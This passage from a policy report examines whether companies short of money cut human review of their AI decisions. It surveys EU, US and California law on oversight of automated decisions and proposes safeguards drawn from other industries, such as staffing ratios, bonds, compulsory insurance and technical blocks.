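| CPA Practice Advisor | Over 1,000 US workers | Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder | Workers' own habits |

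A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect a survey's questions and interpretation than its counts. Sinch's survey found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicted successful deployment better than a company's spending or its rules for governing AI. Sinch, which sells such infrastructure and benefits from this conclusion, tells readers in a brochure, "The problem isn't your AI. It's your comms infrastructure." But the causation could also run the other way, because people whose agents work well may be happier with the infrastructure those agents use. The 74% rollback figure supports the sales message less directly, so there is less reason to suspect it.

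A large sample does not remove the bias caused by who chooses to answer. McKinsey weighted its responses by each country's share of the world economy, which corrects for having too many replies from one country but not for companies interested in AI being more likely to reply. Companies in financial trouble may be especially hard to reach, since their managers have more urgent work.

### Asking about finances and oversight together

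None of these surveys compares human oversight at financially weak and strong companies. VentureBeat found that 70% of organisations with at least 2,500 employees allowed or were building towards release without human approval, against 64% of smaller ones. Only 57 large organisations took part, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. Size is also only a rough guide to a company's finances, as it was with job cuts.

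McKinsey's comparison of "high performers" with other companies can mislead as evidence about financial distress. To qualify as high performers, respondents had to attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. A $1 million contribution from AI is 1% of a $100 million profit but 10% of a $10 million profit, so the less profitable company is more likely to qualify. The percentage also doesn't show how much a company owes.

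A useful survey would ask about one AI system at each company, preferably the one that decides the most customers' cases. For the last full working week, and the same week a year earlier, it would ask:

- how many cases the system handled
- how many of them a person examined before the decision took effect
- how many hours people spent examining them
- how many decisions they changed.

If a company's reviewers spent 400 hours on 20,000 cases last year and 300 hours on 40,000 cases this year, review time fell from 20 hours per 1,000 cases to 7.5. The company can say in both years that people review its AI. The person who runs the review team should answer the survey, because a finance director may not know the hours. The survey would still not measure how many errors the reviewers missed, which requires a test with planted errors.

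The financial information should come from company accounts or the finance director. It should include debt, interest coverage, any breach of loan terms and, for listed companies, how close profits came to analysts' forecasts. Researchers would need to compare companies that are in the same industry and use AI for similar work.

The sample would have to include enough companies in distress. Suppose 30% of distressed companies had cut review time per case, compared with 20% of sound ones. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 300 companies in each group. If one company in ten is in distress, a random sample would need about 3,000 companies to include that many distressed ones. VentureBeat's June survey would have included about 16 distressed companies. Researchers could save money by oversampling companies with weak financial statements.

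The survey of financial executives run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks would be a sensible place to start, because it has already asked about both AI and financing constraints. It reaches only around 500 to 700 companies per round, so researchers would have to combine several rounds. They should also keep the answers of companies that later close, because studying only the survivors could leave out the companies that cut human review of AI most deeply just before they failed.

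## What the law now requires of firms that deploy AI

A company whose staff do very little review of its AI can often still obey the law, just as it can truthfully say in a survey that people review its AI. The main legal duties in the European Union and the United States require a qualified person to be available, to take part in a decision, or to make it. None of the duties described here limits how many cases that person may handle in a day.

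At the invented company in the experiments on reviewers, an AI handles 1,000 cases a day, and four reviewers have about two minutes for each case. If a manager cut three of the reviewers to save money, the remaining one would have about 29 seconds per case.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rate people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or set prices for health and life insurance. Claims handling is not on the list, so these duties would probably not apply to Allianz's pet claims system.

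As of late 2026, the high-risk duties did not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses like those above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards were late, and so was the work of setting up national authorities to enforce the rules.

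The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to the provider, usually the company that built the system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a firm that deploys AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. But the firm keeps its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

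The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the Act specifies the number of human overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. For other high-risk systems, one trained person with authority to stop the AI could be nominally responsible for 1,000 or 10,000 decisions a day.

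A regulator could object that someone with 29 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", or that this is too little oversight for the risk. No court has settled this because the duty has not yet taken effect. The provider's instructions could also call for more reviewers, but that would make the software harder to sell. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers for dealing with automation bias. A provider can warn reviewers about the bias, but only the deployer decides how much time they have for each case.

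The 2026 amendment also made it easier for companies to save money on AI training. Previously, they had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must "take measures to support" that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will still need proper training under Article 26, but a company could shorten its courses for everyone else.

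Firms can also save money by keeping old systems. The new duties will not apply to a high-risk system that a provider lawfully sold before they started, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, so a company could install one in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even for older systems. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption quickly. But a company short of money has a reason to put off an upgrade that would oblige it to staff oversight properly.

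National authorities will inspect most deploying firms. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. The European Union has now extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. Countries must also consider the "economic viability" of all these companies when setting penalties. These rules avoid bankrupting a small firm over a mistake, but they also weaken the deterrent for firms with little to lose. If the limited liability argument is right, those firms are the most likely to cut oversight.

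### When a decision counts as solely automated

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018, and the AI Act amendment left it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

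Courts have looked at what human reviewers actually contribute. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute with drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement was more than symbolic. Guidance from European data protection authorities similarly requires the review to be more than a "token gesture" and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

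The EU's Court of Justice went further that December in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if an employee signs the refusal letter.

The invented company would take a real risk if its one remaining reviewer approved decisions at 29 seconds each, although neither court set a minimum time. It could save more by using one of the exceptions to drop advance review and examine a case only when a customer objects. Customers may rarely object. US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health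 insurance claims* (2025). At that rate, a company that refused 100,000 requests a year would have to re-examine fewer than 200, which would take one person less than a fifth of a working year even at two hours each.

Data protection authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can sue for compensation. But cases can be slow, and they often begin with a complaint from someone who suspects that no person considered the decision about them. The SCHUFA ruling came roughly five years after the complainant first asked the agency about the score.

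### Health insurers in California

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, sets a stricter rule for health insurers. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds. A doctor or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue must make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers must also periodically review their software's performance and let the state inspect the software.

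The law sets deadlines for decisions but no minimum review time or maximum caseload. An insurer generally has five business days to decide a request for advance approval, or 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious danger. An inspector can easily count late decisions, but checking for lateness won't identify rushed ones. If an insurer halves its reviewers and keeps the same number of cases, the remaining staff are under pressure to spend half as long on each case to meet the deadlines.

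Signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did, would be hard to reconcile with the duty to consider each patient's history. Proving a violation could require computer records of how long each file was open. The law also requires the denial notice sent to the treating provider to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which may make doctors more reluctant to sign without reading the file.

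Other states chose different wording. The American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care* describes an Arizona law that requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement. Nebraska's law only forbids insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. An insurer could argue that it complies if a clerk glances at the AI's recommendation and agrees, though other rules may still require a clinician.

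Two state departments enforce California's law, one for health care service plans and the other for health insurers. The Department of Managed Health Care surveys each plan every three years and examines a sample of case files, as DMHC (2026) said in a conference presentation. It conducts a follow-up survey within 18 months of the final report. The department can impose a penalty for each failure, and a plan that wilfully breaks the law commits a crime.

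If, just after one survey, a company short of cash dismissed reviewers who cost it $2 million a year, it would save about $6 million before the next. If it also required a return of 26% a year, as in the earlier example of scarce cash, a $4 million penalty three years away would be equivalent to only $2 million today. Complaints could bring the regulator in sooner, but patients seldom appeal.

### Banks' models

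US banks have long had detailed guidance on checking the statistical models they use, for example to decide who gets a loan. In April 2026, the federal bank regulators replaced the main guidance, from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that people with enough expertise, independence and influence challenge a model, and that banks keep monitoring it while it is in use.

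A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the new guidance, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers a traditional credit-scoring model, for example, but not an AI agent that reads loan applications. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to decide on suitable controls for the excluded tools.

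Under the guidance, testing normally comes before a model's first use, but "an urgent business need" may require a bank to use the model sooner. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A manager under pressure could describe almost any profitable launch as urgent. According to the risk-shifting argument, testing before release is also the check most at risk when a firm is in financial distress.

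The guidance also gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A bank could merge its testing team with the people who build its models and still follow the guidance, provided the testing stayed rigorous. Such a merger could save money without doing harm, but an examiner can check whether a separate team exists much more easily than whether a review was rigorous.

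More guidance on AI may follow. The notice *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) announced that the OCC and the other two regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) still described that request as planned.

### How far one reviewer could stretch

| Duty | Who must act | What an inspector can check | Who inspects | When a penalty could come |
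|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Whether people can override and stop the system | Mostly national authorities | After December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deploying firm | Who oversees the system, their training, and at least six months of logs | Mostly national authorities | After December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Deploying firm | Whether a person really influenced the decision | Data protection authorities and courts | Already possible, often years after a complaint |
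| California's SB 1120 | Health plan or insurer | Who decided, whether on time, and a sample of files | Two state departments | Already possible, with routine surveys of plans every three years |
| US bank guidance | Mainly large banks | Tests, monitoring and records, none of them compulsory under the guidance | Bank regulators | None for ignoring the guidance alone |

The harm the invented company could do within these rules depends on what its AI decides. Suppose it is a Californian health plan and its AI recommends refusing 50 of the 1,000 daily requests. A single doctor competent in all the clinical issues involved could spend more than nine minutes on each refusal. Patients might then get a better review than when four people hurried through all 1,000 requests. If the AI recommended refusing 300, the same doctor would have about a minute and a half for each, and the plan could still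 meet its deadlines.

The AI Act does not necessarily require a company that uses a high-risk system in Europe to have anyone read individual cases. A reviewer could watch a dashboard and examine a sample, unless the provider's instructions required more. A company that paid four reviewers $300 a day each and kept only one would save about $225,000 over 250 working days. The Act would not let it dismiss the last reviewer or take away that reviewer's power to stop the system, but it does much less to prevent cuts to oversight that stop short of that.

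### What directors may leave to a machine

Company law adds a more general duty. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring whether the company obeys the law. Beyond that, they may trust their staff unless they have reason for suspicion.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that directors should be able to trust software on the same terms. Fagan's example is a company whose AI prepares tax returns and updates itself when the tax code changes. At present, the board might need to decide whether human specialists should check the updates. If the AI became better than the specialists, Fagan thinks the directors could probably meet their duties without human verification. They would only have to ensure that the AI remained better than people, perhaps by confirming that the software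 was up to date.

The argument depends on the directors knowing that the AI is better. A recent update is poor evidence of that, and a faulty update can cause a disaster, as one did at Knight Capital. Directors would need regular tests against correct answers, which someone has to establish. An AI may also make fewer mistakes than people but far more expensive ones. Fagan predicts how courts might apply general duties, but a specific law would still override them. California, for example, requires a licensed professional to decide on a denial even if the software is more accurate.

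In 2021, a Delaware judge allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, because the complaint described a board with no regular process for overseeing aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. But such claims usually fail, because shareholders have to show that directors acted in bad faith. A board that received a quarterly report on the firm's AI would be much harder to sue, even if one hurried reviewer had supplied the figures.

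### When a company nears insolvency

Directors' duties shift as a company approaches insolvency, though how far depends on the jurisdiction. In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court held in *Sequana* (2022) that directors must consider creditors' interests once they know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or close to it. They should give those interests more weight as the company's position worsens. In Delaware, directors continue to owe their duties to the company. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that creditors of an insolvent company can sue directors for breaching those duties only on the company's behalf.

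Directors could protect some oversight by considering creditors' interests. In the earlier example based on Myers, paying for reviewers benefited the lenders but left the owners worse off, so directors would dismiss the reviewers unless they gave the lenders' interests enough weight.

The shift protects customers less. People an AI has not yet harmed are generally not creditors, so a director could cut the review of insurance denials to save cash for the lenders and claim to be acting in the creditors' interests. A patient who later won compensation would become a creditor, but would usually rank behind lenders with a claim on the company's assets. British directors can also have to contribute their own money if they worsen creditors' losses by continuing to trade after insolvency has become unavoidable. That rule may encourage them to close a failing company sooner, but it doesn't specifically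 require them to keep checking its AI while it trades.

### The case for flexible duties

Lawmakers have good reasons not to set a required number of human reviewers by law. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that US regulators left generative AI out of the new bank guidance because it is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The European Union likewise dropped its plan to require a standard template for monitoring high-risk AI after sale, so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisations.

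A fixed rule can soon become wasteful. For example, a law might require the invented company to spend two minutes of human review on every case. With 20 errors a day, four reviewers cost $1,200 and catch 12, or $100 for each error caught. If the AI improved until it made one error in 10,000 cases, and the reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, each error caught would cost $20,000. The reviewers would probably catch a smaller share, because people miss more when errors are rare, and they would still change some correct decisions. The company might protect its customers better by spending the money on testing, but it would be legally required to keep spending it on review.

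Legal scholar Orly Lobel, whom Fagan cites, goes further. She argues that in some areas the law should move towards removing people from decisions because their oversight causes more problems than it solves. Vaccaro and colleagues' results on people working with AI give this some support, but only where human review has been tested fairly and has failed.

Flexible wording can also be stricter than a fixed minimum review time. If the law required two minutes per case, a company that spent two minutes on each would comply even if its reviewers agreed with everything the AI suggested. Article 22 sets no such minimum, so the Amsterdam court could reject Uber's review as symbolic.

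A company short of money, however, has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation of "necessary support" and wait for the authorities to challenge it. The authorities would then have to find out how the reviewers work and persuade a court that their support is inadequate, which could take years. If the law instead set a fixed limit on caseload, like the staffing ratios some places set for nurses, an inspector would need only the number of cases and the reviewers' hours to check compliance.

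## Oversight requirements that could hold when money is short

A company that can barely pay its staff might break a legal limit on caseload, however easy the limit is to check. The evidence on company finances and safety suggests four tests of whether a requirement would hold in a bad year:

- Outsiders can count what it demands, such as cases per reviewer hour.
- The penalty comes before the accident, because a company that a disaster has bankrupted cannot pay a fine.
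- The company cannot spend the money on anything else, such as an overdue interest payment.
- Someone watches the company more closely as it weakens.

Regulators in other industries already use five designs that pass some of these tests: minimum staffing, extra inspection of weak firms, financial assurance, technical blocks and public reporting. Financial assurance is money, a bond or insurance that a firm secures in advance to pay for harm it may cause.

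### Changing the owners' calculation

An oversight rule has to remove the owners' financial incentive to dismiss reviewers. At the invented company with $30 million of equity, the reviewers cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million error from 5% to 1%, yet the owners gain $780,000 a year on average by dismissing them.

Letting courts award unlimited damages against the company would change nothing, since a $1 billion judgment would cost the owners the same $30 million as a $100 million one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) makes the same point about AI developers. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) nevertheless relies on liability. It outlines a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI models pay for catastrophes their models cause, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property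 damage, even if they had been careful. The outline exempts deploying firms and does not mention bonds or insurance. Such a law might influence a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but applying the same rule to the invented company would not make it keep its reviewers.

The owners would keep the reviewers if they had more of their own money at stake. They now have $30 million to lose. At $49.5 million, keeping and dismissing the reviewers would be worth the same to them, so they need more than another $19.5 million at risk. If they deposit an extra $20 million that goes to the victims of a disaster, keeping the reviewers is worth $47.52 million to the owners, compared with $47.5 million for dismissing the reviewers. The deposit has to be new money, because if the company locks up $20 million of its existing $30 million, the owners still have only $30 million to lose.

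A struggling company would find it hard to raise the $20 million deposit, so a regulator would do better to require it when a company first uses AI for serious decisions than to wait until the company is in trouble. The deposit has a yearly cost even for a healthy company. If investors expect a return of 10% and the deposit earns 4%, it costs $1.2 million a year on top of the reviewers' wages.

A fine for the missing check can be far smaller. Suppose an inspector has an even chance of discovering, before any accident, that the reviewers are gone. A fine of about $1.64 million then costs the owners $820,000 on average in a year without a disaster. Dismissing the reviewers is then worth 0.95 × (30 − 0.82), or $27.72 million, the same as keeping them, so a slightly larger fine makes keeping them worth more. If the inspector would notice only one time in ten, the fine would have to be about $8.2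 million.

Fines also stop deterring a company that has little equity left. If the chance of detection is 50%, even a fine that takes everything the company has is too small once its equity falls below about $3.8 million. The regulator then needs the power to suspend the AI system.

### Staffing that grows with the work

California has limited hospital nurses' caseloads since 2004. A nurse may look after at most five patients on a general medical or surgical ward, and two in intensive care. An inspector can check compliance by counting nurses and patients, and the state can fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation even if no patient was harmed.

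The evidence that such limits help patients is mixed. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that California's rule raised staffing at hospitals that had fallen short of it, but saw no clear improvement in patient safety there. A 2021 study of Queensland, Australia, by Matthew McHugh and colleagues found that deaths fell at hospitals covered by a new ratio, and that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. Ratios can evidently protect staff numbers, but the benefit depends on what the extra staff do.

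A simpler version, used on railways, is a fixed minimum crew for each train. In July 2013, an oil train that a lone driver had parked for the night rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance, a small fraction of the damage, and filed for bankruptcy the next month. Investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The US railway regulator admitted in 2019 that it had no conclusive statistics on whether one-person crews were less safe, but in 2024 it required two people on most trains.

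An AI version could set a maximum number of cases per reviewer hour. If the limit were 30, a company with 1,000 cases a day would need about 33 hours of review a day, roughly what its original four reviewers provide. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the system's logs with the payroll. At $300 a day for each reviewer, the rule would cost about $1.20 a case.

A desperate company could list managers or trainees as reviewers while they did other work. It could also combine several decisions into one "case", or describe the AI's output as advice that needs no review. The rule would have to define a case by its effect on a customer and count only the hours a person spent with files open. This would protect the reviewers' time but wouldn't show whether they caught anything. The company could also spend the wage money on something else and risk the fine, so the fine has to be large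 enough, and inspections frequent enough, to outweigh the saving.

### Closer inspection as a firm weakens

On December 19, 2005, a wing broke off a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane shortly after take-off from Miami, killing all 20 people on board. The airline had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008), a report for US accident investigators, examined why the FAA, the US aviation safety regulator, had not watched the airline more closely.

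FAA inspectors already had instructions to watch for financial trouble, but the instructions did not specify when to start looking or how bad the trouble had to be before they should change the inspection plan. A government review in 2005 found that inspectors received financial data only on request and seldom asked for it. One airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in their database. At Chalk's, a transport official who monitored airlines' finances had asked the FAA inspector about flights cancelled for maintenance, but the inspection plan stayed the same.

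In March 2006, the FAA introduced a system for scoring airlines. Inspectors look for three signs of financial weakness: the airline has postponed discretionary spending such as training, sold assets such as spare parts, or lost valuable suppliers. An airline with all three scores one or two out of ten. Inspectors add this to scores for safety and the workforce, and must start a formal risk review if the total is low. The same signs would suit a company that uses AI, since postponing reviewer training is a symptom of money trouble and may also cause reviewers to miss errors.

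It is unclear how well extra inspection works. Rose thought her airline results could help regulators decide where to send inspectors. But according to Groff, credit scores and profits mostly reflect past trouble, and inspectors have found them little help in predicting which airlines are unsafe. The FAA once kept a list of "distressed carriers" but dropped it because it could not defend the ratings.

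Financial data on small firms may not exist. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that a study of 303 inspected airlines found financial data for the right period for only 59. A regulator of AI would have the same difficulty with unlisted companies. It could require any company that uses AI for serious decisions to report a breach of its loan terms within days, because workplace safety violations tend to rise after such a breach.

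US bank regulators go further and tie their powers to a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money as a share of the bank's assets. Under a 1991 law, they sort banks into five bands by capital. A bank that drops into a lower band must submit a recovery plan and limit its growth. If its capital is almost gone, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days. These rules leave officials less room to delay in the hope that a bank will recover. But capital often falls only after a bank is already in trouble. Congress's auditors found in 2011 that the rules had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund, and Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top band when it failed in 2023.

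A company that wants to avoid attention can delay its accounts, move debt to a related company or bring in extra reviewers for the day of an inspection. Unannounced visits and computer logs would make it harder to use extra reviewers this way. The main burden falls on the regulator, because closer inspection takes more people. The FAA's more thorough system needed more inspectors for each airline, which delayed its spread to the whole industry.

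### Bonds, and guarantees that fail when needed

Oil and gas producers have to plug wells that have stopped producing so that they do not leak into groundwater. A small producer could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving the well to the state. In 2001, Texas passed a law that required every producer to secure money for plugging in advance, usually through a bond from an outside company. The requirement took effect for each producer when its annual licence was due for renewal, starting in March 2002.

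Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule substantially improved small producers' environmental record. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that the number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly 23%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by about 69%. The blowout figure compares statewide totals before and after the law, so it cannot show which firms improved.

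This is close to a direct test of the limited liability argument. The rule gave small producers, whose owners had little to lose, a reason to avoid harm they could never have paid for. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers set prices partly by a driller's safety record and that large drillers' violations hardly changed.

The benefits came partly from firms closing. The share of producers that left the industry rose by five or six percentage points in the year the rule took effect. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28% left that year, up from 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Exits did not jump in neighbouring Louisiana, so a general slump in the oil business is an unlikely explanation.

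Bonds have not permanently solved the problem. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up Texas's abandoned wells at $202 million. Bonds fail partly because they are too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 US states, required bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. An AI bond could also become too small if a company's AI took on more cases or riskier ones while the bond stayed the same.

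Companies also find ways around the duty to plug wells. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a complaint that some firms keep a well producing a tiny amount to avoid paying to close it. Other firms sell their wells. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of four states in which idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later, with a larger difference when the buyer was small. Some sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a weak well going, but a sale can also move the duty to a firm that will never be able to pay.

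A company that uses AI could avoid responsibility for human oversight by moving its automated decisions to a subsidiary or contractor with almost no money. That firm would employ the reviewers and dismiss them when cash ran short, and a customer harmed by an error could recover little from it. To prevent this, the law could keep the oversight duty with the company whose customers receive the decisions.

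Coal mining shows why a company's own promise is not enough. US law lets some states accept a self-bond, in which a mining company guarantees the cost of restoring the land, backed only by its own finances. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) reports that three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 while they had about $2 billion in self-bonds, so the guarantees were weakest just when the states might have needed them. In the invented company, a self-bond would be a promise to pay from the same $30 million that the owners already stand to lose.

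In 2015, Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond with something more secure. The company went bankrupt before complying, and the state let it keep mining because the income made it more likely to restore the land eventually. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement. Taxpayers did not have to pay to restore the land, but the state could not enforce its rule while the company was too financially weak to comply.

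Bonds usually cover payments to victims rather than reviewers' wages, so a fund that pays for continuing work would come closer to protecting oversight. GAO describes trust funds in Pennsylvania, held by foundations and monitored by the state, that pay for long-term treatment of polluted mine water. Similarly, a new US airline must show that it can cover its start-up costs and a quarter of its first year's operating expenses. A company whose reviewers cost $2 million a year could put a quarter of that, $500,000, into a trust that can pay only for review. The reviewers could continue for three months after the company ran out of cash, while a regulator decided what to do with the AI. The law would have to keep the trust out of creditors' reach.

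### When an insurer's price would protect reviewers

Compulsory insurance could put an insurer's money at stake instead of the owners'. Suppose the law requires the company with $30 million to insure itself against the whole $100 million error. Ignoring the insurer's overheads and profit, a fair premium is $1 million a year with the reviewers and $5 million without them. If the insurer can see whether the company still has reviewers, the owners keep them, because their wages and the lower premium together cost $3 million a year, which is less than the $5 million premium without them.

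If the insurer cannot tell whether a firm has kept its reviewers, it charges the same premium either way, and dismissing them saves the firm $2 million. Because the insurer pays for any disaster, even owners with $200 million, who kept their reviewers when uninsured, would dismiss them. Victims would be compensated, but more people would be harmed.

The insurer does not have to catch every dismissal of the reviewers. If it charges $5 million when it discovers that they have gone and $1 million otherwise, the owners will keep them as long as the chance of discovery is more than half. The policy also doesn't have to cover the whole loss. An accurately priced policy covering $25 million would cost $250,000 with the reviewers and $1.25 million without them. The owners would still lose everything else in a disaster, so keeping the reviewers would be worth $27.47 million to them, compared with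 $27.31 million for dismissing them.

Policies of that size exist. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that specialist AI policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million. A policy at the lower end of that range would be enough to change the decision of the invented company's owners, but the policy and the company's own money together would cover only about half of the victims' losses.

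Insurers would have trouble checking that human reviewers are in place. According to CSIS, they cannot tell which AI models their customers run or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. More than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, companies would have to either stop using AI for the decisions that required coverage or break the law.

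In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to do little for AI safety because they did little for cybersecurity. Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, partly because customers and brokers disliked closer inspection. They mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security did not lower them. Insurers also lacked data on which safeguards worked, and the lawyers they hired after an attack sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been missing.

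Weil is more hopeful, arguing that an insurer that has to pay for mistakes has good reason to judge risk accurately, as insurers did when they inspected steam boilers. By contrast, several recent US proposals would have AI developers choose and pay private auditors, who could win business by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Connecticut has created a trial scheme for certifying companies. Weil would add compulsory liability insurance for developers. He accepts that no insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, so premiums would not reflect them.

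Neither side discusses reviewers at deploying firms, whose work insurers might find easier to assess. Weil notes that insurers already base workers' compensation premiums on an estimate of the employer's payroll and correct them at the end of the year. They could set premiums the same way using estimates of reviewer hours and AI cases. Payroll is easier to verify than the settings of a security system, and an insurer could plant errors to check whether reviewers catch them. Human review is therefore one of the few AI safeguards that an insurer could plausibly price, at least for errors frequent enough to generate useful claims data.

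A company short of cash might stop paying the premium, overstate its reviewers' hours or buy cover from an insurer that is itself close to failure. GAO found an example of the last problem in Alabama, where a failed bonding company had guaranteed $760,000 for four mines and the state had recovered only $127,000. A law could require the insurer to tell the regulator as soon as cover lapsed, and require the company to suspend the AI.

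### Blocks that stop the work

A technical block stops an automated process until it meets a condition. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to stock exchanges have had to use automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits before they reach the market. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule in 2012, but fined the firm $12 million only after its trading losses.

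Partial blocks can fail too. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls stopped $255 billion of it, but the rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million two years later. The block on part of the order worked far better than the warnings, which depended on a busy person reading them.

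A block could prevent an AI system from acting on a case until a reviewer has had the file open for a minimum time. A company that dismissed reviewers would then lose income straight away, even if no inspector had noticed they were gone. Suppose the company with 1,000 cases a day earns $5 from each, and the block requires two minutes of review. If it dismisses two of its four reviewers, it saves $600 a day in wages but can complete only about 500 cases, so it loses $2,500 a day in income.

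The effect reverses where delay saves the company money. An insurer that cannot refuse a claim without review might leave it waiting. The law could instead require the insurer to pay any claim that nobody has reviewed by the deadline. An insurer with too few reviewers would then have to pay in full the claims it could not refuse in time. Some of those claims would be invalid, so the rule would suit small, routine claims better than large ones that may be fraudulent.

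An inspector can test a block by submitting a case that it should stop, which is simpler than judging a company's written procedures. But a company short of money could use an "emergency" override every day, raise the threshold so that fewer cases need review, or tell reviewers to open several files at once and wait. A block that required only a signature would not have stopped Cigna's doctors from signing denials in batches. Tamper-proof logs of overrides and threshold changes would help, and the regulator could require the software's supplier, rather than the company using it, to control the settings. The main drawbacks are the expense of building the block and the delay it causes, including to correct decisions that a customer needs quickly.

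### Publishing the number of reviewers

The European Union already requires very large online platforms to publish how many people they employ to moderate content in each EU language. These moderators work alongside automated systems that remove posts, so they resemble the people who review other AI decisions. A 2024 report by X, formerly Twitter, showed that it had cut its moderators by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. The European Commission asked for an explanation in May 2024. X had taken on about $13 billion of debt when Elon Musk bought it in 2022. The report does not show that the debt led to the cut, but it allowed outsiders to learn about the cut within months, without waiting for an accident.

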